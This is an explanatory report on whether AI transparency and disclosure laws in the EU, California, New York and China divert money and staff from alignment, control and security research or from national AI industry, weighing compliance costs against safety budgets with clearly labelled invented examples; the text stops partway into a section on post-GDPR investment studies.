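# Whether AI transparency and disclosure rules displace investment in alignment and security research

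## What do AI transparency rules require, and what are they said to displace?

AI transparency rules are laws that require companies to disclose that AI made a picture, that a chatbot is not human, how a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, or that a model has caused harm. The European Union, China and several American states have adopted such rules since 2024, and most were in effect by December 2026.

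There are two kinds of AI transparency rules. Content labelling rules require AI-generated text, images, audio or video to carry a visible notice or a machine-readable mark. Developer disclosure rules require companies that build AI models to publish or report their safety plans, test results and incidents. The difference matters because the two kinds can apply to different companies. An advertising agency that has to label a deepfake employs no AI safety researchers, so the labelling duty cannot take researchers away from safety work. A large AI developer that also sells an image generator is subject to both kinds.

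The displacement claim, made by critics of transparency rules, is that the rules draw money, staff and political attention away from work that would make AI safer or make a country better able to build it.

### The claim and its terms

The weak form of the claim is that transparency rules shift some resources away from safety work. Engineers build watermarking tools when they would otherwise have worked on making models safe, or a legislature uses a session to pass labeling rules when it might have funded research. The strong form is that total safety falls, because the lost work would have protected people better than the disclosure does. Almost any legal duty satisfies the weak form, since complying takes at least some staff time. To establish the strong form, a critic has to estimate how much work is lost, how much safety that work would have provided, and how much the disclosure itself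 provides.

The claim concerns four kinds of investment. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, for example by changing how a model learns from human feedback. Control research looks for ways to limit the harm a system can do if alignment fails, such as having a second model check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. Security means protecting models, their weights and the systems around them against theft, misuse and unauthorised action. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Industrial capacity is a country's own ability to build and run advanced AI, which requires chips, data centres, power, firms and skilled staff.

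Industrial capacity fits poorly in this list because more of it does not by itself make AI safer. A country could lose data centres because of a rule while its safety research grew, so a fall in capacity would support the weak form of the claim without settling the strong form. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* come with a statement that the EU is "boosting research and industrial capacity while ensuring safety and fundamental rights". The Commission presents this as a summary of its policy and does not argue that the goals never compete.

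The full displacement claim combines several narrower arguments that different people make for different purposes. One concerns misplaced trust. A post on the European Law Blog describes an "implied authenticity effect", in which people who see labelled AI content come to find unlabelled content more truthful. Another concerns cost. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, legislators conceded "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". They were mainly explaining why they had postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems, for which technical standards were late, so the remark is weak evidence about labels or safety reports. A third argument is political, and people who favour disclosure make it too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, warns that lawmakers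 who respond too early risk entrenching ineffective policies. None of these arguments shows that alignment or security research has lost money.

### Rules on labelling content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides its duties between providers, who develop an AI system and market it under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains what each must do. A provider must make sure people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless a reasonably well-informed person would find it obvious. It must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text. Source code is exempt, as is the output of tools that only assist with standard editing. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output.

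Deployers must give a notice that people can see or hear without special software. They must label deepfakes no later than a person's first exposure to them, and the provider's hidden mark does not count as a label. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or health. This duty does not apply if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of the text or an editor has exercised real control over it; a spell-check is not enough. Deployers who run emotion-recognition or biometric categorisation systems must tell the people exposed to them. All these disclosures go to the people who encounter the system or its content, and deployers do not have to report routinely to a regulator.

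Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amending regulation made one exception, giving providers whose generative systems were already on the market by then until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The European Union said this would give them time to adapt without disrupting the market. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note from the day after that deadline, confirms that the transition is over. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and national market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice and rely on it to show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties. The European Commission says that companies that don't sign will have to show compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

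California's equivalent is the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). The National Law Review reports that a first amendment, AB 853, moved the act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 to match the EU's timetable. A second amendment, SB 1000, changed who the act covers and what they must do. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), SB 1000 took effect on 30 September 2026, the day the governor signed it. The act had covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the act now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, with an exemption for assistive technology until 2029.

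Where technically feasible, these providers must embed a "latent disclosure" in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. This hidden record identifies the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation or alteration, and the individual item. The duty does not cover text. Providers must also offer the public a free tool that reads the record. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 1000, the bill dropped an earlier duty to offer users the option of a visible label, so Californians who want to know where an image came from may have to run it through the tool.

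According to the same analysis, the existing penalty is $5,000 per violation and each day counts as a separate violation, so a single breach that lasted a year would incur about $1.8 million in penalties. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can bring a case.

The act also affects licensees, online platforms and device makers. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), which describes the law as it stood in August, explains that a provider must require its licensees by contract to keep the hidden disclosure working, and must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. According to the bill tracker GovBuddy, AB 853 added a duty for large online platforms to detect whether the content they distribute carries compliant provenance data, and one for makers of cameras and recorders to offer users a latent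 disclosure option from 1 January 2028. The act does not cover products that offer only games, television, streaming, films or interactive experiences without user-generated material, according to a California Assembly analysis.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, have applied since 1 September 2025. Providers must add a visible or audible notice to content that could mislead the public, and must write an implicit label into the file's metadata. Platforms must check for that metadata and tell users when they find or suspect synthetic material. The Measures set no fines themselves, and regulators punish breaches under existing laws and regulations.

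### Rules on what developers disclose

In the EU, Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act govern general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies build products on. These articles have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU's 2026 changes to the Act's timetable did not affect that date. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models that pose systemic risk. Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose such risk. These providers must evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August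 2026, again up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

The amended AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers more than catastrophes. It includes a person's death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights (full text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

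Article 55 is only partly a disclosure rule. It also imposes duties to reduce risk and secure the model, which form a safety floor, meaning a legal minimum level of safety. Any measurement of European developers' security spending after August 2025 would therefore combine the effects of the reporting duty and a direct order to invest in security.

California's SB 53 comes closer to pure disclosure. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework describing which risks they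 test for and what they will do at each level of risk. They must also update it annually, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). The policy tracker PolicyRisk adds that they must publish any material change within 30 days, with a reason, and that all frontier developers must post a transparency report when they deploy a model.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Everyday harms, such as a misleading advertisement, fall far below these thresholds.

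Some of what SB 53 obliges companies to disclose never reaches the public. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large ones also send it confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. Both are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the CalMatters digest of the bill. The public instead gets a periodic report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. If disclosure works by embarrassing companies into better practice, the confidential incident reports can contribute little, although officials can still act on them.

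A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a statement that the law prohibits, or breaks its own framework, according to a California Legislature analysis. Only the Attorney General can sue. A California Assembly analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state does not prescribe how safe that framework has to be.

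Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as a deliberate response to an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers risk choosing the wrong rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. The law lets companies design their own risk management, but makes them disclose the evidence behind it and gives public bodies the means to check it. On this account, disclosure helps prepare for later and perhaps stricter policy, which is nearly the opposite of displacement. But the report was written to guide the law's implementation, and its account reflects what the law's supporters hope for, so it needs the same testing as the critics' fears.

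New York and Illinois have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to a summary by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law, SB 315, goes beyond publication. Tam says it will require annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028.

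The US federal government has relied on voluntary safeguards. Tam lists bipartisan proposals in Congress for mandatory audits, incident reports and evaluations before deployment, none of which had become law when he wrote.

### Displacement as a difference between two worlds

Displacement is the amount by which a rule reduces an investment. It is D = I₀ − I₁, where I₀ is what a company or government would have invested without the rule and I₁ is what it invests with the rule. Only I₁ appears in the investor's accounts.

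Suppose a developer spends $40 million on control research in the year after a disclosure law takes effect. If it would have spent $45 million without the law, displacement is $5 million. If it would have spent $40 million anyway, displacement is zero. If it would have spent only $30 million, displacement is minus $10 million, because the law has increased investment. An observer who sees only the $40 million cannot tell which case applies. Low safety spending doesn't by itself show displacement, since it may have other causes, such as pressure to release products before a rival does or a shortage of people who can do the research. Nor does a growing safety budget rule displacement out. In an industry whose revenue is rising fast, the budget could double and still be smaller than it would have been without the law.

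Comparing spending before and after the start date does not settle the matter either, because companies prepare for laws in advance. SB 53 took effect three months after it was signed, and anything developers did to prepare in that time would count as "before".

The calculation also depends on what would have happened without the rule. The legislature might have passed nothing, or it might have passed a safety floor. The same disclosure law could show an increase in security spending when compared with no law and a large loss when compared with a safety floor. Two people can therefore agree on every figure in a company's accounts and still disagree about displacement because they assume different alternatives. Anyone who gives a figure for displacement should say which alternative they are assuming.

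Some spending is hard to classify as either compliance or research. When a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, the results may go into a legally required report and also show its researchers what to fix. A rule's compliance cost is only the money and staff time that a company would not have spent without the rule. For a developer that already ran the tests and published a safety framework voluntarily, that may be little more than paperwork and legal review.

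### Four routes

Displacement could come about in four ways, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

The simplest way these rules could displace research is through budgets, since money and staff hours spent on marks, tools and reports are not available for research. This reduces research only if total resources are more or less fixed, or if the same scarce specialists have to do both jobs. A company that can hire another lawyer without dismissing an engineer does not face this trade-off, but a small provider newly covered by SB 1000 might.

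Disclosure rules can change a company's incentives to invest even where compliance costs almost nothing. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious legal department may advise promising less, and the company may then invest only enough to keep that promise. Publishing frameworks could also increase investment, if customers or staff compare them and favour the stronger one.

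The argument about implied authenticity suggests that transparency rules could displace research investment by changing what people believe. People who see labels and published safety reports may conclude that somebody is handling the problem, and so demand less of companies and governments. The European Commission instead expects Article 50 to help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". Experiments can measure whether people's trust becomes more accurate or merely higher, but an experiment on trust in images doesn't show whether any budget changes as a result.

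The last route to displacement is political. A government that has passed a transparency law can say it has acted on AI, and may then find less support for minimum safety standards or public research funding. But the first incident reports may equally give it the evidence it needs to ask for both.

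## How large are compliance costs beside spending on safety research?

Transparency rules can substantially reduce safety budgets only if compliance costs a noticeable amount compared with what the same organisation spends on safety. At the largest AI developers, even tens of millions of dollars in compliance costs would be tiny compared with spending on computing power. Compliance could still take up much of the time of the few people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and at a small company the money could matter too.

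### What governments and developers spend

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has more than 100 technical staff. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist, writing in Mint, puts its annual budget at about £66 million and its 2025 award from the British government at £240 million. The award equals 3.6 years of that budget, so it probably covers several years and overlaps with the annual figure. The columnist puts the equivalent US agency's budget at $10 million a year. The British budget is nearly nine times as large, at roughly $88 million (at about $1.33 to the pound). These rounded figures come from a column that argues for giving the institute more power, and they cover all its work, including testing that may not count as research.

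Neither institute sells frontier models, so the disclosure laws don't impose developers' reporting duties on them. Similarly, a foundation that funds alignment research at a university files no transparency report, so a disclosure law could hurt that research only indirectly, for example if companies hired the researchers away to do compliance work. The share of AI papers that deal with safety would be a poor measure of such a loss, because companies keep some of their research unpublished and a count of papers doesn't reflect how much computing power each one required.

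Developers bear the duties directly, so their safety budgets matter most here. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made its finances public on 26 October 2026, when it filed a prospectus for an initial public offering. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, but this does not show how much it spends on safety.

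Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, an analysis from the data company GlobalData, attributes about $2.4 billion of this to serving paying customers. The other $6.5 billion or so would include computing power for research, including any safety experiments. This breakdown doesn't isolate safety spending because it sorts spending by function, so an experiment to stop Claude from deceiving its users would be counted together with an experiment to make it better at coding. A figure for safety spending may appear elsewhere in the prospectus, which has nearly 440 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

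Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports a $200 million commitment to work with governments and study AI's effects on economies and society. Counting this as safety research spending would be a mistake, because it doesn't fund alignment research, control research or model security. Some real safety costs, meanwhile, may not be listed in the accounts. The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay can set a developer back and reduce its revenue, but it would not appear in a total of safety salaries and computing bills.

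Staff numbers have the same limitation. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The whole company grew 5.6-fold, so a safety team that grew fivefold over the same period would have become a smaller share of the workforce.

All these Anthropic figures are self-reported, and the prospectus cover carries the standard warning that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy. Companies also emphasise different things to different readers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety when it addresses investors. It might have reason to stress those costs to legislators. A developer that voluntarily announced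 a safety budget would therefore need to define what it had counted, which is one argument for the later proposal that developers disclose such spending in a standard form.

Spending on computing power is much easier to find, because investors want to know about it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November Anthropic had disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Much of it extends to 2045, and $70.7 billion is due in the year to 30 September 2027. The company's total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

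The British institute's annual budget is about an eighth of one per cent of that $70.7 billion. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost roughly $49 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the British budget would have covered less than two days of it and the American agency's about five hours. Capital spending across the whole industry is larger than this one company's, but adding commitments like Anthropic's to the cloud companies' construction budgets would not give the total. That sum would count a data centre Anthropic rents twice, once as Anthropic's commitment to pay rent and once as the owner's capital spending.

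### What compliance costs

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, legal scholars who say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, take their definition of compliance costs from the OECD in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It covers what businesses spend on meeting a rule and what governments spend on running it. For businesses, they separate administrative costs, such as producing paperwork, from substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product.

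California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose mostly administrative costs, since they require documents and reports. Content marking takes more substantive work, because engineers have to change the product to mark each image or recording. The EU's rules for general-purpose models include minimum safety requirements, so a single cost estimate for them would cover more than disclosure.

The dollar figures that O'Keefe and Frazier collect come from other fields, and they vary enormously with what a rule demands:

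- California estimated initial compliance with its Consumer Privacy Act at about $55 billion, a bill shared by companies across the economy.
- Financial crime rules cost companies in the United States and Canada an estimated $61 billion.
- Quality requirements at nuclear plants account for an estimated 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of steel.
- The average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulation-related tasks, according to a 2022 working paper by Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang.

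The last figure is the easiest to apply to a developer. If Anthropic matched the average and paid its compliance staff the same as their colleagues, about 71 of its 5,300 employees would work on regulation full time. They would handle every kind of regulation, from tax to employment law, and only some of them would be needed for AI transparency.

Compliance can cost much more than this in banking. O'Keefe and Frazier quote an estimate from a 2015 law article that HSBC was spending $750 million to $800 million a year on compliance with financial crime rules, equal to a quarter of the operating budget of its US business. But banks have to monitor customers and transactions continuously. SB 53 should cost a developer more as it releases more models, but not as more people use them. Only the law's incident reports resemble the monitoring that banks do.

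These comparisons don't show how much it costs to comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU duties or content marking. They do suggest that a sound estimate would have to separate shared costs from those specific to each law, and fixed costs from those that grow with use. A developer can probably reuse much of its California framework in New York, so complying with the second law should cost less than complying with the first. Content marking has a large fixed cost because engineers have to build the marking system and the public detection tool, but marking each additional image then costs little. Development costs may therefore differ much less than revenues between a company with a hundred customers and one with a hundred million.

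Judging roughly by the penalties, a company that cared only about money would be willing to spend far more on complying with the EU rules than with SB 53. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the EU's 3% of annual turnover would be about $1 billion for a company with a turnover of $33.2 billion, the revenue Observer reports for Anthropic's first nine months of 2026. Reputation may matter more than either fine, and penalties are a poor guide to the cost of compliance, since a form that costs little to complete can carry a heavy fine.

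Governments pay too. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an early version of AB 1064, a California bill on chatbots for children, which would have set up a standards board at a cost to the state of $7.5 million to $15 million a year. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The board would have cost about as much each year as the Mint columnist says the federal government spends on its AI testing agency. California would have paid for the board, so it would not have taken money from the federal agency, but administering even a narrow AI rule can cost as much as running a small research institute.

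### The arithmetic of displacement

The share of a developer's safety spending that a rule displaces through its budget is

share displaced = f(1 − w)C / S

where C is the annual cost of all the work that the rule requires and S is annual safety spending. The safety budget bears a fraction f of C, and the developer would have done a fraction w of that work without the rule. The factor (1 − w) keeps only what counts as a compliance cost in the strict sense.

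The cases below are invented, and none describes a real company.

| Invented case | C | S | f | w | Share displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer that already does most of the work | $10m | $200m | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1% |
| The same developer, if it already did nearly all of it | $10m | $200m | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25% |
| The same developer, if it did none of it before and the safety budget pays for everything | $10m | $200m | 1 | 0 | 5% |
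| Small company | $2m | $5m | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8% |

In the first case, $5 million of the bill comes out of the safety budget. The developer would have spent $3 million of that anyway, so safety spending falls by $2 million, or 1% of the $200 million budget. The small company's bill is a fifth as large, but its safety budget is only a fortieth as large, so it loses 8% of its safety spending.

The third case gives the largest possible share displaced, C/S, because f cannot exceed 1 and w cannot fall below 0. If compliance costs a developer $10 million, it can displace at most 5% of a $200 million safety budget. A critic who says the law displaced 10% must be relying on something other than the cost of compliance, such as a change in incentives.

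S matters as much as C, and its value depends on what counts as safety research. Suppose that 1%, another invented figure, of the $6.5 billion that Anthropic spent on computing for purposes other than serving paying customers went to safety research. That would be $65 million in half a year, or $130 million in a full year, before any salaries. A loss of $2 million would then be 1.5% of the full-year total. If the true share were 10%, the same loss would be 0.15%. Some of the disagreement could come from the definition alone. Training a model to follow its users' intentions makes it both safer and a better product, and S will be far larger if all of that training counts.

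The formula can overstate the loss in two ways. First, it holds the safety budget fixed, so every dollar spent on reports is a dollar less for research. Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Grandhi, and could easily replace $2 million. If its managers chose not to, the reason would be an internal budget decision, not a lack of money. Second, the formula gives the extra work no safety value. If a law leads a developer to run a test for dangerous abilities that it would otherwise have skipped, the formula counts the cost of the test as displacement, even though the test is safety work.

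At the other end of the market, a start-up that employs no safety researchers has S = 0, so the formula does not apply to it. Marking duties could still slow its products and so affect national industry. In the 8% case, displacement requires a company that is small enough for C to be a burden but still does serious safety research, which is unusual at that size.

### Who does the work

f depends on who does the work. Lawyers and compliance staff can follow changes in the law, check drafts against it and deal with regulators. Product engineers can build marks and detection tools, so f should be close to zero for content marking unless a company assigns the work to its safety team. Safety researchers are hardest to replace when a developer has to decide which risks to test for, run the tests or work out why a model caused an incident. These tasks arise under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's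 rules for general-purpose models.

A developer's accounts may not show this division. If the legal department interviews researchers for a safety report, the department's hours count as compliance, but the researchers' hours may be recorded as ordinary research, making measured f too low. Measured f could also be too high if a manager charges an entire testing programme to a new law even though the team had run the same tests the year before.

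Compliance work may also fall on a handful of people, which its dollar cost does not show. In another invented case, a developer releases three models a year, and each legally required report takes four safety researchers six weeks of work they would not otherwise have done. That makes 72 person-weeks a year. If each researcher costs $1 million a year and works 46 weeks, the total is about $1.6 million, or 0.8% of a $200 million safety budget. For that same amount, the reports take up 4% of the qualified researchers' time if 40 people at the company can do the work, but a fifth if only eight can.

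A rich developer could hire more safety researchers, but perhaps only by taking them from someone else who does safety research. The Mint columnist reports that the British institute's technical staff came from universities and AI safety organisations as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that many took a pay cut to join. Governments and developers are evidently recruiting from the same pool. If a regulator hires one researcher to read safety reports and a developer hires another to write them, both organisations may grow while the field loses two people's research. Universities and companies can train more researchers over several years, so the shortage should be worst just after a law takes effect.

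Deadlines make the problem worse. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which is likely to be a busy time for the people who test it. Anthropic's revenue was about $16.9 billion in the September quarter, based on totals from Observer and Grandhi, and Grandhi says models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of it. That is over $140 million a day. A day's delay would have cost much less, because customers would have kept paying for older models, but managers still have a strong reason to pull researchers off a long project when a report is late. A company can replace the wages, but interrupting a study for six weeks may delay it by more than six weeks.

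Compliance estimates that count only dollars leave out delays, which can be long. The US National Environmental Policy Act, for example, requires federal agencies to write an impact statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 Government Accountability Office report that put the cost of a statement at $250,000 to $2 million and the average time to complete one at 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years. SB 53 is unlikely to cause delays on that scale because it does not make developers wait for approval.

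### Whether AI will make compliance cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI itself will reduce these costs. Much compliance work happens on computers, and AI companies are building agents that can do more and more computer work, so the cost of reaching any given level of safety assurance should fall. They call this use of AI "automated compliance". Paul Ohm, a law professor whose essay they discuss, expects the cost to fall close to zero, while O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of it to remain.

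They cite the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era rule on emissions from power stations, as an example of technology making an earlier rule cheaper. Estimates of its compliance cost fell well below the first ones, largely because renewable energy kept getting cheaper. The analogy is imperfect because renewable energy was a cheaper way to achieve the result the rule required, whereas an AI system that writes a safety report makes the report cheaper without making the model any safer.

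Their list of tasks shows where the savings would come. The middle column below adds the staff who would most naturally do each one.

| Task | Usual staff | O'Keefe and Frazier's view |
|---|---|---|
| Following changes in the law, filing transparency reports, writing to regulators | Lawyers and compliance staff | AI agents could help to reduce the cost |
| Running safety benchmarks and automated attacks on a model to find its flaws | Engineers and safety researchers | Plausibly automatable, and some developers already automate such attacks |
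| Protecting model weights against hackers | Security engineers | Many parts automatable in principle |
| Having people attack a model to find new risks | Safety researchers and outside experts | Resists automation |
| Guarding a data centre | Security guards | Outside what a computer-based agent can do |
| Waiting a fixed period before releasing model weights | Nobody, since the cost is the delay | Resists automation |

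Pure disclosure laws require little of what is in the last three rows. SB 53 does not tell developers how to guard a building or make them wait six months before a release. Such duties belong to a safety floor. Automated compliance is therefore a better answer to complaints about the cost of disclosure than to complaints about stricter rules. The exception in those rows is testing in which people attack a model by hand, because SB 53 penalises a developer that promises such tests in its framework and does not carry them out.

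The engineering part of compliance appears to be getting cheaper already, judging by Anthropic's figures. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and in the third quarter its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Mint's list of figures from the prospectus. A company with such tools should be able to build a system for marking images faster than before. But Anthropic sells these tools, and the amount of code is a weak measure of useful work. O'Keefe and Frazier themselves advise scepticism about companies that claim to automate compliance, because those companies are trying to attract customers.

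Displacement need not fall in proportion to the total cost of compliance. The invented developer described earlier has a $10 million bill, half of it borne by the safety budget. Suppose AI cuts the half that lawyers and product engineers handle by 80%, but the half that needs safety researchers by only 20%. The total bill then falls by half, to $5 million, while the safety budget's part falls only from $5 million to $4 million. This raises f from 0.5 to 0.8, so if w stays at 0.6, the share of safety spending displaced falls only from 1% to 0.8%. Displacement would instead fall faster than the total cost if AI took over testing faster than legal work, which is possible because tests that run on a computer and produce a score are among the easier tasks to automate.

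Someone also has to check the automated work. A developer that lets its model draft a report on its own dangerous abilities would need people who can tell when the draft is wrong, and they would probably be the same specialists. Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of the two scholars' argument, notes that companies tend to give regulators inaccurate or outdated data under many disclosure rules. AI could help keep those records up to date, but it could also make it cheaper to produce long reports that nobody has examined.

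O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause under which a regulation takes effect only once AI can handle compliance cheaply. Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports, without authorisation, the weights of a model that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The bill would come into force one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify such models. The system would have to wrongly flag or wrongly clear no more than 1% of models and cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation. O'Keefe and Frazier offer all these numbers only as illustrations. Such a price cap might matter more to small companies than a threshold that exempts them, because it limits the cost for everyone the law covers.

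The scholars point out several weaknesses in the idea. A dangerous ability could appear before the tool that makes compliance cheap, so the law would take effect too late. An administration that disliked regulation could delay the finding for years. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous model could use the automated test as a training signal, adjusting the model until the test flagged it. The scholars also concede that it would be hard to measure how much a tool would save real companies, because its price leaves out the hours that staff spend preparing data for it and acting on its results.

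SB 53, the EU's duties for general-purpose models and the marking rules took effect on fixed dates, whether or not such a tool was available. Developers have therefore had to pay for compliance at today's level of automation, and cheaper methods can reduce only future costs. If a developer cancelled a safety project in early 2026 to free up staff, the project would not automatically restart when compliance became cheaper.

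Even very cheap compliance would have an opportunity cost, which O'Keefe and Frazier define as the difference between what a company's resources would have earned in their most productive use and what they earned in compliance. In the Lawfare article, they warn that automation might not reduce this cost. For safety research, it could even rise. If AI tools let a researcher run ten experiments in the time that one used to take, a week spent on a legal report displaces ten times as many experiments as before. Automation would reduce displacement only if it cut the hours needed for compliance faster than it raised the value of each hour.

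## Do disclosure rules hold back industrial capacity?

Even if rich developers can afford to comply with disclosure rules, a country may still lose part of its AI industry if investors respond to the rules by funding start-ups elsewhere. Critics make this argument most often about Europe, which regulates technology more heavily than the United States and has far fewer large AI companies. Most of their evidence concerns data protection law, which restricts companies in ways that disclosure rules do not.

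### The case against Europe's rules

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known version of the argument in *The future of European competitiveness*, a 2024 report requested by the European Commission's president. He called the ambitions of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, "commendable". But he warned that the two laws overlap and that member states enforce the GDPR differently, creating uncertainty that could shut European companies out of early AI innovations. He saw an "unavoidable trade-off" between strict upfront safeguards and lighter rules that promote investment. Legal Dive quotes his count of about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators, a burden he thought favoured larger companies, often from outside the EU.

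*Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives an economic reason to worry about such a burden. It argues that companies already do less research than would be best for society, because inventors capture only part of the value of what they invent, and that rules that are too strong make this worse. Its example is nuclear power. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and the industry settled on light water reactors, which even people at the time did not consider the most promising design. However, the paper is mainly concerned with bans, restrictions and liability, which can stop an experiment, whereas a developer that has to publish its test results can still run the experiment.

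A year later, in a September speech titled *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones. He was milder about the AI Act, saying that its first rules had caused no major complications and that the codes of practice that most major developers had signed "have clarified responsibilities". He wanted to pause only the next stage, which covers high-risk systems in areas such as health and critical infrastructure. He did not ask the EU to suspend the disclosure duties for general-purpose models, which had begun the month before.

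More than 40 European chief executives had also asked for a pause of the high-risk rules, according to Slaughter and May's *Can Brussels change*. A Commission official replied that a pause "is not on the table", although Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, 'radical simplification' of GDPR* that talks on a delay were already under way. In 2026 the EU postponed those rules through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing late standards and a heavy compliance burden. It left the disclosure duties almost untouched, which suggests that legislators did not believe disclosure was holding European industry back.

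Computer Weekly reports that in 2025 an association of AI firms and financiers pledged €150 billion for European AI on condition that the EU drastically cut its roughly 100 technology regulations. This is a very direct claim that rules are keeping money out of Europe, but it was made as a bargaining position. The association also wanted better skills and harmonised rules on data centres, networks and energy. We can't tell from the pledge how much of the money, if any, depended on disclosure rules.

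### What happened to investment after the GDPR

Economists have studied the GDPR more closely than any AI law because it is older. The EU enacted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. To estimate what would have happened without it, the venture capital studies use a comparison called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Europe after − Europe before) − (US after − US before)

The change in the United States stands in for the change Europe would have seen without the law. This gives a way to estimate I₀, the unobservable investment described earlier.

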